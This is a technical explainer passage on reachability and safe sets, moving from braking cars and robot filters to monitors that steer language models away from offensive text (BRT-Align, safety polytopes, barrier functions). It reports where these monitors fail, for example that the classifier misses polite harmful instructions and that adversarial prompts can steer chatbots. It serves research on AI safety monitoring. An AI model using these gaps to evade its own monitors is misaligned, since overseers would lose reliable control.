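The size of *V* depends on how the designer measures the margin. Measuring *h* in car lengths instead of metres would rescale *V* but leave it zero at the same states. *V* is also not a probability of failure. A car parked 12 metres from the wall has the same value as the one doing 24 metres per second at 60 metres, even though only the moving car must brake fully at once to keep its margin.

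*V* changes smoothly across the boundary, so a program can locate *V* = 0 between two grid points. A designer could instead calculate how long the controller can delay failure, but that function jumps at the boundary. Just inside 48 metres, the car can delay the crash for almost four seconds. At any greater distance it can avoid the crash indefinitely, so the function's value is infinite. Mitchell and colleagues criticise time-based functions because such jumps are hard to approximate on a grid. These functions also don't show how safe the safe states are.

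### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Real systems move continuously and face disturbances. Mitchell and colleagues treat the situation as a game in which the controller tries to keep the margin high and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the disturbance *w*, tries to bring it down. They prove that the solution of the following equation describes the tube exactly:

∂*V*/∂*t* + min{0, max over *u* of min over *w* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*)} = 0, with *V*(*x*, 0) = *h*(*x*).

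Time runs from a negative starting time up to zero, when the period of interest ends. The parts of the equation work as follows:

- *V*(*x*, 0) = *h*(*x*) covers the case with no time left, where the smallest margin is the present one.
- *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is now the velocity of the state, and ∇*V* is the slope of *V* in each state variable. Multiplying them variable by variable and adding up the results gives the rate at which *V* changes as the system moves.
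- The controller picks *u* to make this rate as high as possible, and the opponent picks *w* to make it as low as possible.
- The minimum with zero means that a longer period can lower *V* but never raise it. In their proof, Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent freeze the system at any moment, so that a system that has entered the failure set can't escape by coming out the other side. Without this term, the equation would give only the set for the final moment, and would miss the drone that has already passed through the smoke.
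- ∂*V*/∂*t* is the rate at which *V* changes as the starting time gets later. For the equation to hold, moving the start earlier must lower *V* at exactly the rate that the opponent can force.

For the braking car with no time limit, *V* no longer depends on the starting time, so the first term is zero. *V* has slope 1 in distance and −*v*/*a* in speed. If the driver brakes at a rate *b*, distance changes at the rate −*v* and speed at −*b*, so *V* changes at the rate −*v* + *vb*/*a*. Under full braking, *b* equals *a*, so this rate is zero and the margin stays the same. At 24 metres per second on a dry road, braking half as hard reduces the margin by 12 metres every second.

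Now suppose the road may slope downhill, which reduces the braking deceleration by up to 1 metre per second per second. The opponent always picks the steepest slope, so the formula becomes *V* = *d* − *v*²/(2(*a* − 1)). At 60 metres and 24 metres per second on a dry road, the margin falls from 12 metres to 2.4.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* how to adapt the equation to a target the system should reach. If *h* is negative inside the target, the controller now minimises and the disturbance maximises.

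The opponent in this game sees the controller's current action before choosing the disturbance, which is the opposite of the order in Liniger and Lygeros's robust kernel. The order matters when a driver has to pick a lane, but not for a car on a slope, where the effects of braking and slope add together. Mitchell and colleagues give the opponent this advantage so that they never underestimate the unsafe set. They acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic for unknown quantities that stay constant. If an aircraft's weight is uncertain, for example, the game allows it to change arbitrarily during the flight.

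Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a pursuit problem with a known exact solution. Two vehicles travel at constant speed and can only steer, and the pursuer tries to get within a certain distance of the other. Compared with about 240,000 exact points on the boundary, the program's largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 per cent of a cell. These errors are small, but they could fall on either side of the true boundary, so the program could still leave some doomed states out of the tube.

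They also applied the method to recorded flights over northern California and Nevada, where failure meant two aircraft coming within five nautical miles of each other. In about 1,600 examples, it caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms. This suggests the method would work well as a warning system. However, air traffic controllers had intervened in some of these flights, so the recordings can't show directly which aircraft would have come too close without intervention.

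### The cost of a grid

A program usually solves the equation on a grid of states, so memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of variables, as they do for the viability kernel. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10⁴ points and six need 10¹². At eight bytes per value, the first grid needs 80 kilobytes and the second 8 terabytes. Mitchell and colleagues note that halving the grid spacing with three variables multiplies the running time by at least eight. In 2005 they could work interactively with up to three variables, while four or five were slow but feasible.

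A computer with 100 times the memory can handle only one more variable at this resolution. Choosing better variables can help more. In the pursuit problem, each vehicle has two coordinates and a heading, which makes six variables. But only their relative position and relative heading affect whether the vehicles meet, so three variables are enough, and the grid shrinks from 10¹² points to 10⁶.

Some systems also split into smaller parts that a program can analyse separately. Bansal and colleagues report that this made it possible to compute tubes for a quadrotor drone with ten state variables, a computation that would have needed 10²⁰ points on a full grid. Many systems do not split so neatly, so researchers use approximations instead, often with neural networks.

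### Guaranteed bounds at any grid resolution

Like Saint-Pierre's algorithm, standard Hamilton-Jacobi programs give no guarantee on any particular grid. The 2025 method of Tabbara and colleagues calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each grid cell, and its results are guaranteed at any resolution. It over-approximates the set of states that are doomed to fail. It also gives an inner approximation of the *reach-avoid set*, the states from which the system can reach a target without failing on the way. Both approximations are conservative.

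The method simulates one step from the centre of a cell and draws a box around the result, large enough to contain the next state of every point in the cell. The size of the box depends on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. For the braking car with one-second steps, an error of 1 metre in distance and 1 metre per second in speed can become one of 2 metres in distance, so the box has to be twice as wide as the cell. The method computes the pessimistic value by assuming that the system lands in the worst cell the box touches, and the optimistic value by assuming that it lands in the best one.

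For a reach-avoid task, the pessimistic value also gives an upper limit on how long the system takes to reach the target. The method discounts the reward for each step the system takes to get there, so a high value is possible only if it arrives soon. If the reward is at most 0.5, the discount factor is 0.96 and the pessimistic value is 0.1, the system must reach the target within 39 steps.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the reach-avoid version on five systems, using a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. The last column of the table gives the share of the state space that the method proved to be inside or outside the reach-avoid set.

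| System | State variables | Time (seconds) | Share classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, which has no control | 2 | 292 | 97.7% |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 2.9 | about 83% |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 1,301 | 88.0% |
| Vehicle that accelerates in two directions | 4 | 1,910 | 94.3% |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 64 | 11.5% |

For the car at constant speed, the program ran once on a uniform grid of 1.7 million cells. For the other systems, it repeatedly split the cells it could not classify.

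Tabbara and colleagues compared the method with two existing programs on the constant-speed car. ROCS 2.0, which also gives guarantees, took 18 seconds at a similar resolution and certified less of the reach-avoid set. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi program took 8,046 seconds, but this time is not directly comparable because that program solves a continuous-time problem over a fixed period, while the new method works in discrete steps with no time limit.

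They also checked the guarantees by simulation. When the task was only to avoid the obstacle, the method certified 973,616 cells as safe. They started the car from a random state in each of these cells and ran it for 1,000 steps, and its margin never fell below the pessimistic value. For each of the 464,032 cells certified as unsafe, they tried every possible sequence of actions from nine starting states, and all of them ended in failure.

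The guarantees hold only for the model that the program analyses, which is simpler than a real vehicle. The model has no disturbances, so a car certified as safe might still fail in a strong wind. The program also checks for failure only at the end of each step, which was 0.3 seconds in most of the tests, so a car that clips the edge of an obstacle between two checks counts as safe. The car could only steer left, steer right or go straight ahead. With more choices, every safe state would still be safe, and some states where failure was unavoidable might become safe too.

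The number of state variables remains a serious limit too. With the five-variable bicycle model, the program ran out of memory in its ninth round of splitting cells. The table shows its result after eight rounds, when 88.5 per cent of the state space was still unclassified. A designer who wanted a guarantee would have to treat all those states as unsafe.

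## Estimating safe sets for systems too large to compute exactly

With nine state variables, a grid of useful resolution is too large for any computer to store. Researchers therefore replace the grid with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes a state and returns an estimate of its safety value. The memory required depends on the size of the network, not on the resolution of a grid. But the estimate can be too high or too low in any state, so researchers have to check the resulting safe set.

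### Why discounting makes learning converge

On a grid, a program can start with *V* = *h* and apply the exact recursion until the values settle. A network's first estimates are arbitrary, so it needs a recursion that leads to the right answer from any starting guess. The exact recursion has more than one solution, so it may settle on the wrong one. The discounted recursion avoids this by weighting the present margin *h*(*x*) by 1 − *γ* and the result of the exact recursion by *γ*.

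To see why, suppose that two guesses for *V* differ by at most *D* in any state. Choosing the best next state cannot widen this gap, and neither can taking the smaller of the result and *h*(*x*), since *h*(*x*) is the same for both guesses. The recursion then multiplies the gap by *γ*, so the guesses differ by at most *γD* after one round and *γⁿD* after *n* rounds. Such an operation is called a contraction. The recursion leaves the true solution unchanged, so taking that solution as one of the two guesses shows that any other guess converges to it. Removing 99 per cent of the initial error takes 44 rounds with *γ* = 0.9 and 459 with *γ* = 0.99.

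*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with introducing the discount for this purpose in 2019. A smaller *γ* gives faster convergence, but to a less accurate answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets *γ* as the probability that the episode continues. With *γ* = 0.9, the episode has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step, so it may end before a doomed car crashes, which is why the car's value can be positive. Some designers therefore raise *γ* towards 1 as training proceeds.

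In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A neural network estimates the value of taking a given action now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. For each recorded step, the program applies the discounted recursion to the network's current estimates, then adjusts the network to bring its output closer to the result. This requires only a simulator or recordings, not a formula for the dynamics. But the proof of convergence assumes that the value in each state can change independently of the others. A network has to fit all states with the same limited set of numbers, so it may settle on a different function.

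### A test with six state variables

Li and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on three carts that move along separate tracks, each with a position and a speed. The controller could push only the first cart, and a disturbance pushed that cart with half as much force. To stay safe, the first cart had to keep at least 2 units away from each of the others.

They sampled 1,000 starting states from the viability kernel that the network had learned and simulated 600 steps, or 12 seconds, from each. The carts stayed safe in 79.2 per cent of the runs. They then trained a network to find a backward reachable set, the states from which the controller can bring the carts to a target. Of 1,000 starting states sampled from the learned set, 70.0 per cent reached the target within 600 steps.

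Li and colleagues give two reasons for the kernel's higher success rate. First, 600 steps may be too few for some starts to reach the target. Second, a single control error can push the carts away from the target, whereas a controller inside the kernel can make several errors as long as it acts correctly at the boundary. Both are plausible, but the first also means the two figures are not directly comparable. With the time limit, a late arrival counts as a failure, but a run counts as safe even if the carts would have collided at step 601.

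More importantly, about a fifth of the starting states in the supposed kernel led to failure. The network may have included states from which no policy could avoid failure, or its policy may have failed in states that a better one could have handled. The first error is easy to make here because this experiment used the form of discounting that gives every safe state a value of exactly zero, so a small error in the network can misclassify a state.

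A designer can reduce such errors by adding a penalty that lowers all the learned values. Li and colleagues tested this on a task in which the first cart had to reach a target without coming too close to the others. The success rate rose from 85.4 per cent without a penalty to 88.4 per cent with a small one and 91.3 per cent with a larger one, which also shrank the learned set by 17.5 per cent. In theory, the penalty yields an inner approximation, from which every start should succeed. The theory assumes that training finds the exact solution, which is why 8.7 per cent of starts still failed with the larger penalty.

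### DeepReach

When the designer does have formulas for the dynamics, they can train the network using the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself, without examples of correct values. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. The program picks random states and times, puts the network's output into the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides.

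A second error term compares the network's output with *h* at the final time, where the correct value is known. Without this term, the network could learn a constant function, which can satisfy the equation but gives no information about safety. Training begins at the final time and gradually extends to earlier times, so that the earlier estimates build on the known values.

The equation contains the slopes of *V*, so the network must approximate these accurately too. Most networks at the time computed functions made of straight-line pieces, whose slope is constant within each piece and jumps between them. Bansal and Tomlin built theirs from sine waves, which have smooth slopes. On a pursuit problem with three state variables, the other designs they tried had errors about ten times as large.

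On that problem, DeepReach misclassified 0.43 per cent of states by volume after 16 hours of training. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same pursuit with six variables instead of three, and DeepReach reached similar accuracy after 17 hours. Adding variables therefore does not always lengthen training much, although here the extra variables did not make the underlying problem more complicated.

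A harder problem had nine variables, with one pursuer and two vehicles trying to escape. A common shortcut is to analyse each pair of vehicles separately. DeepReach found unsafe states that this shortcut misses, in which the pursuer could force the two escaping vehicles to collide. They did collide in a simulation that started from one of these states. No exact solution exists for comparison, so it is unknown how many such states the network missed. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network's inevitable errors make a theoretical guarantee difficult.

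Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, showed that a learned value function can still improve a controller. They added one to a planner that looked only 0.15 seconds ahead, and required each plan to end in a state with a non-negative value. A simulated robot arm with 12 state variables succeeded from 11 of 15 starting states, compared with 3 without the value function. They note that a learned value function provides no formal guarantee until someone verifies it.

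### Safe sets from camera images

All of these methods need a list of state variables and a formula for the margin to failure. Neither is available for a robot that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues replace both with learned components:

1. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*.
2. A *world model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
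3. A classifier, trained on images that people or a simulator have labelled, estimates whether a latent state is a failure.
4. Reinforcement learning solves the discounted recursion on sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot does not have to spill more sweets to learn from them.

The result is a *latent safety filter*. It predicts the state the robot's next action leads to, and if that state's value is too low, it substitutes the action of a learned safety policy.

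Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it wrongly classified just 0.3 per cent of states as safe. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which a perfect controller could avoid it, compared with 246 for a policy trained with the exact state.

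The results were weaker for harder tasks. A simulated robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, and the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent of 50 runs. When a real robot arm lifted a bag of Skittles, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, but about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had a spill. This test was demanding because the base policy was trained on demonstrations of an unsafe way to lift the bag.

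### When the world model lacks data

Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly solved latent value function would give assurance only with respect to the training data. In one test, they trained the car's world model on data without right turns. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This error makes the filter too cautious, but missing data can also make it too permissive.

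*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data contained no images of a car entering a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car enter.

Their correction treats unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. The predictions tend to agree where the data contained many examples and differ where it contained few. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the program adds that step to the failure set, and the recursion then finds the states from which the robot cannot avoid such steps. The measure has to account for the current state and action as well as the predicted state, because a false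 prediction can look ordinary.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a score on data kept out of training. For instance, they could choose a threshold that only 5 per cent of the held-out runs exceed. A new run from the same source would then have about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones. In one test with the car, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43 per cent with a looser one.

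They compared the filters on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, using 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The correction prevented a third of the remaining failures, but it overrode the robot five times as often. Seo and colleagues note that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the safety of the whole system. The world model can also be wrong about familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this during operation by comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes. When the errors grow, the filter checks a wider range of possible latent states and uses the lowest value among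 them.

Better predictions cannot help if the latent state omits something important. If a camera can't show whether a car's brakes are hot, cars with hot and cool brakes may have the same latent state. The filter must either allow an action that is dangerous for one or block an action that is safe for the other. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how many safe actions a filter has to block for this reason.

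### Safety rules in ordinary language

These filters have a fixed failure set, so a new safety rule normally requires retraining. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that takes a written instruction, such as "avoid the milk box", as an additional input. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, combines the instruction, the camera images and the robot's position into one latent state, so the same scene can have different values under different instructions. If the proposed action is unsafe, the filter searches for the most similar action that it estimates to be safe.

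The filter was tested in simulation on the same 50 scenes for each task. The robot had to move a block or wipe up dirt without touching the named objects. One version of the filter received the exact positions of the objects, and the other used cameras.

| Result | No filter | Exact positions | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
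| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced collisions, but they were still frequent, and the robot became much worse at its tasks. In a separate test of moving a block, the collision rate doubled from 26 to 52 per cent with objects that had not appeared in the filter's training. Using exact positions did not solve the problem, so poor vision explains only part of it.

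The training also relied on the simulator's exact distances to decide what counted as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether existing vision-language models could identify failures from images instead. The most accurate of the eleven models detected only 56.4 per cent of failures. A new rule is easy to state in ordinary language, but these results do not support a claim that the robot will follow it.

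### What sampling can guarantee

A designer can test a learned safe set by simulating the learned policy from many starting states in it. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use such tests to correct the set as well. Suppose the network gives a state a value of +3, but the policy fails from there. They then remove every state with a value of 3 or less. If they could find the highest value among all the failing states, the states above it would certainly be safe. They search for it by sampling:

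1. Draw *N* random starting states from the current safe set and simulate the policy from each.
2. If any run fails, find the highest value among the failing starts, and remove all states with that value or less.
3. Repeat with new samples until a whole batch contains no failures.

The guarantee comes from the last batch. In the simplest case, the designer fixes the set and the policy first, then draws *N* starts independently. Suppose that more than a fraction *ε* of the starts lead to failure. Each run is then safe with a probability below 1 − *ε*, so all *N* are safe with a probability below (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. If the designer chooses *N* so that

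(1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *β*,

then a set this bad will pass the test with a probability of at most *β*. Solving for *N* gives *N* ≥ ln *β* / ln(1 − *ε*). For *ε* = 0.001 and *β* = 10⁻⁶, the result is 13,809 runs. If all of them are safe, the designer can say with 99.9999 per cent confidence that at most one start in 1,000 leads to failure.

The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. Lowering *β* to 10⁻¹² for extra confidence only doubles the number of runs, but setting a stricter failure rate of *ε* = 0.0001 raises it about tenfold, to roughly 138,000. Doing this many runs is practical in a simulator, but on a real robot even 13,809 one-minute runs would take nearly ten days without a break.

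The final runs must be new, because reusing the runs that helped to choose the set makes the result too favourable. Repeatedly changing and retesting the set also gives a bad set more chances to pass by luck. Lin and Bansal use a more cautious formula and a *β* of 10⁻¹⁶, which require 75,683 runs per batch for the same *ε*. Their search usually ends within four rounds.

They applied this to a DeepReach network for three vehicles with nine state variables. The correction removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set. In a million more runs from the remaining states, about five failed, well below the permitted 1,000. They also stopped training another network much too early, and the correction still produced a set that passed the test. Sampling can therefore compensate for a poor network, but only by discarding safe states along with unsafe ones.

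Requiring a batch with no failures can exclude much of the safe set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow *k* failures and replace (1 − *ε*)ᴺ with the probability of seeing *k* or fewer. For the three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed share of safe starts from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent increased the certified set from 56 to 81 per cent of the state space. They also show that conformal prediction leads to the same formula, so using it would not give a stronger guarantee here.

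### Average-case and worst-case coverage

A sampling guarantee puts an upper bound on the failure rate for starts drawn from the same distribution as in the test, but it doesn't show that any particular start is safe. Suppose one start in 100,000 leads to failure. A batch of 13,809 random runs has an 87 per cent chance of containing no failures, and the guarantee that at most one start in 1,000 fails is still correct. But an attacker who finds a failing start can cause a failure every time.

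Ordinary use can also differ from the test. If some starts are up to 20 times as common in use as in the test, the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that a weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for this difference when these ratios are known. The ratios are unknown when an attacker chooses the starts, and the attacker can concentrate on a single one.

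To cover the worst case, the samples have to come close to every possible state, which is much harder. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study this for forward reachable sets, the states in which a system can end up. They prove that the number of independent samples needed to locate the whole set to within a distance *r* grows in proportion to

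(e^(*LT*)/*r*)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of state variables, *T* is the duration, and *L* limits how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. Halving *r* therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 with six variables and by 512 with nine. The result applies in the worst case to every method that uses independent samples, so a cleverer way of analysing them can't avoid it.

Searching deliberately for extreme outcomes may find problems sooner. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues found that such a search needed fewer samples, but the difficulty still grew with the number of variables. Their proof doesn't cover searches that use earlier results to choose the next sample, so those might do better. A search that finds no dangerous start is still weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

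The guarantee also covers only the dynamics in the test. If the simulator has no wind, 13,809 safe runs don't guarantee safety in wind. Adding random wind would cover typical weather, but not a gust that always comes at the worst moment, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work in both papers. The guarantee doesn't cover failures after the simulated period either. For a latent safety filter, runs inside the world model would repeat the model's mistakes, so the test needs real runs or an independent simulator.

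## Safe sets learned for language models and AI agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process has a state and a rule for the next state, so researchers have begun to apply reachability to it. They first applied it to the text itself, then to *agents*, systems in which a language model takes actions such as buying goods or deleting files.

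### Text generation as a dynamical system

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses the simplest choice of state, the text so far. The model is then the policy, the next token is the action, and the dynamics append that token to the text. This description is exact, but it has too many states for a program to list. With the 128,256 tokens of the Llama 3 models, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible texts of only three tokens.

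The *key-value cache* is an equally exact state made of numbers. It holds the intermediate results that a model stores for every token at every layer so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) point out that this state grows with each token, which makes it impractical for safety analysis. In Llama2-7b, which has 32 layers, each token adds about 262,000 numbers, so the state for a 100-token text has about 26 million.

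Karnik and Bansal therefore use a fixed-size substitute, the embedding of the last token at layer 20. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and in Llama2-7b it has 4,096 numbers however long the text is. The starting state is the embedding of the prompt, so a safe starting set is in effect a set of prompts.

The embedding doesn't fully determine what comes next, so it isn't a state in the strict sense. It reflects some of the earlier text because the model mixes in information from earlier tokens at every layer. But to compute the next token, the model also uses the cached numbers for all the earlier tokens, which the embedding leaves out. Suppose a user asks for a ten-sentence story that ends with an insult. During the second sentence, the embedding may contain little trace of the insult, although the cache still holds the request. A harmless story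 could have almost the same embedding at that point, and a value function that depends only on the embedding must give both stories almost the same value.

Karnik and Bansal also assume *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible continuation. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer one time and an offensive one the next. For these systems, a safe starting set must be defined with a limit on the probability of failure.

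A user's later messages are a disturbance, since the developer does not choose them. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) studied how far such messages can steer a model. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. Under their assumptions about well-trained models, for any given meaning, some prompt leads the model to it with at least a small probability, and under further conditions a user can reach it almost certainly. They conclude that an adversary could steer a chatbot into any state, but that designers can add safeguards to keep it away from undesirable ones, much as a robot's path planner avoids obstacles.

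Soatto and colleagues call their analysis a provisional first attempt, and it does not cover step-by-step reasoning by the model. If their result holds for a particular chatbot, and that chatbot can express harmful answers, then without safeguards no starting state is safe against every user. A useful safety claim would have to assume either limits on what users can type or a safeguard in the system.

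### How BRT-Align works

Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the backward reachable tube. It has four parts:

1. **Failure classifier.** An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. The margin to failure is 0.5 minus this probability, so text with a probability of 0.7 has a margin of −0.2 and counts as a failure.
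2. **Value function.** Karnik and Bansal collect a model's answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful topics, and record the embedding at each token. They then train a small neural network to predict the lowest margin in the rest of the answer.
3. **Monitor.** The network evaluates each new embedding during generation. If the value is zero or less, the monitor raises an alarm, and the developer can have the program stop or pass the conversation to a person.
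4. **Steering.** If the value falls to a chosen threshold, the program tries random changes to the embedding within a fixed distance and keeps the change with the highest predicted value.

One version trains the network by reinforcement learning, using the discounted recursion with *γ* = 0.99. A simpler version labels every token with the margin of the finished answer, which corresponds to a backward reachable set instead of a tube. If an answer is offensive halfway through but inoffensive as a whole, only the reinforcement-learning version treats it as a failure.

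Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which every possible steering input leads to failure. But the recursion they use for training has no maximum over steering inputs, so the network learns to predict what the model will do without steering. An alarm therefore means that the unsteered model is probably heading for offensive text, but steering may still prevent it. Steering often helps, since BRT-Align produced inoffensive answers to between 54 and 85 per cent of the prompts that otherwise led to offensive ones.

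The viability kernel would not be very informative here, because a controller that can end an answer at any token can always avoid offensive text. Every text that is not yet offensive would therefore be in the kernel. It is harder to keep the text inoffensive and still give a useful answer.

### What BRT-Align detects and prevents

The table shows how well four monitors classified answers from Llama2-7b. RE-Control is an earlier method that also learns a value function, and the safety polytope is Chen and colleagues' method.

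| Monitor | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, reinforcement learning | 98% | 75% |
| BRT-Align, simpler version | 96% | 84% |
| Safety polytope | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

BRT-Align is the only useful monitor of the three methods in this test, but it would still raise many false alarms. About 14 per cent of Llama2-7b's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive. At that rate, the reinforcement-learning version of BRT-Align would flag about 350 of every 1,000 answers, of which roughly 215 would be harmless.

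Karnik and Bansal report that this version warns 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. That is only a few words, enough for a program to intervene but not for a person reading along.

They then tested steering on five open models. The table's middle columns give the share of otherwise offensive answers that became inoffensive. The last column, from a single training run, gives the share of all answers that were inoffensive without and with BRT-Align. All BRT-Align figures are for the reinforcement-learning version.

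| Model | Polytope | RE-Control | BRT-Align | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

BRT-Align did best on every model, but the overall gain on gpt-oss-20b, the largest model, was tiny. If steering corrected two thirds of that model's offensive answers and changed no others, more than 99 per cent of all its answers should have been inoffensive. The actual share was lower, so steering may have made some harmless answers offensive, although the two columns of results are not strictly comparable because one averages five training runs.

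The success rates warrant caution for two other reasons. The same classifier defined failure during training and judged the results, so steering may partly have found text that the classifier misjudges. Karnik and Bansal also chose the steering settings using the test set of BeaverTails, one of their three benchmarks.

For Qwen2-1.5B, the program could move the embedding by a distance of up to 100, which is more than the length of the longest embedding measured, 80. Steered answers were usually less closely related to their prompts, and some made little sense. In one example, Llama2-7b generated a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

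The failure set is also narrow. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that it covers only offensive language, not misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A polite answer with accurate instructions for making a poison could count as safe.

### Polytopes and barrier functions

Chen and colleagues draw the boundary of the safe set directly among a model's embeddings. Their *safety polytope* is a region with flat sides, like a cube but in many more dimensions. Each side represents one learned rule,

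*φ*ₖ · *f* ≤ *ξ*ₖ,

where *f* is a list of features computed from the embedding, *φ*ₖ is a direction and *ξ*ₖ is a threshold. A text counts as safe if it satisfies every rule. Training adjusts the rules so that safe examples satisfy all of them and each unsafe example breaks at least one. If an embedding falls outside the polytope during generation, a program moves it to a nearby point inside before the model picks the next token.

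Chen and colleagues tested this against nine kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 13 to 0.3 per cent on Llama2-7B, from 56 to 3 per cent on Ministral-8B and from 28 to 12 per cent on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, but Ministral-8B's answers to many of the attacks became incoherent.

These results look very different from those of Karnik and Bansal, who found that the polytope flagged almost every safe answer. Chen and colleagues trained it on attack prompts, while Karnik and Bansal trained it on ordinary answers with few offensive examples. A polytope that works on one kind of data may therefore be useless on another. The polytope also learns to sort embeddings by their labels, without modeling how the embeddings change as the text continues, so it can warn about future text only if the labels reflect what happened later.

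A *control barrier function* brings the dynamics back in. It is a function *b* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In every state, the controller must have an action that satisfies

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*αb*,

where *α* is a positive constant. With *α* = 0.5, *b* may fall at a rate of up to 2 when it is 4, but only 0.1 when it is 0.2, and it may not fall at all at the edge. A set with such a function is a viability domain, so a controller that respects the limit never leaves it.

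In 2024, Miyaoka and Inoue applied this idea to text with CBF-LLM. Karnik and Bansal explain that the method constrains the probabilities of the next token. The 2026 survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes a filter of this kind that removes words that would take the text past a toxicity limit. Developers can add the filter to a finished model without retraining the model. But checking a classifier score at every word does not make the score a barrier function, because each word may pass the check until every fluent way to finish the sentence fails it. The filter then has to produce clumsy text or stop.

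*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns barrier functions with curved boundaries from a model's embeddings. In tests on four families of models against ten attacks, the method greatly reduced the attacks' success. It also steered 58 to 79 times faster than the safety polytope, because it uses a formula instead of the search the polytope needs.

Tran and colleagues' training data labels every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, including a harmless opening, so the learned function can give some early warning, much like the simpler version of BRT-Align. But their steering formula assumes that the controller can move the embedding in any direction at any speed. A car with such control could stop instantly, so every position short of the wall would be safe. The assumption removes the main difficulty that viability theory addresses. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees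 depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property.

Stronger proofs exist for idealised models. The survey reports that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights if a controller adds one token in front of every prompt. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They prove that their filter keeps the text at least a chosen margin from the toxicity threshold, provided the text starts far enough away. Their proof treats the model's layers as a continuous flow, requires a smooth classifier, and lets the controller adjust the first token's embedding continuously and without limit. They say that their guarantees do not describe the behaviour of a deployed language model.

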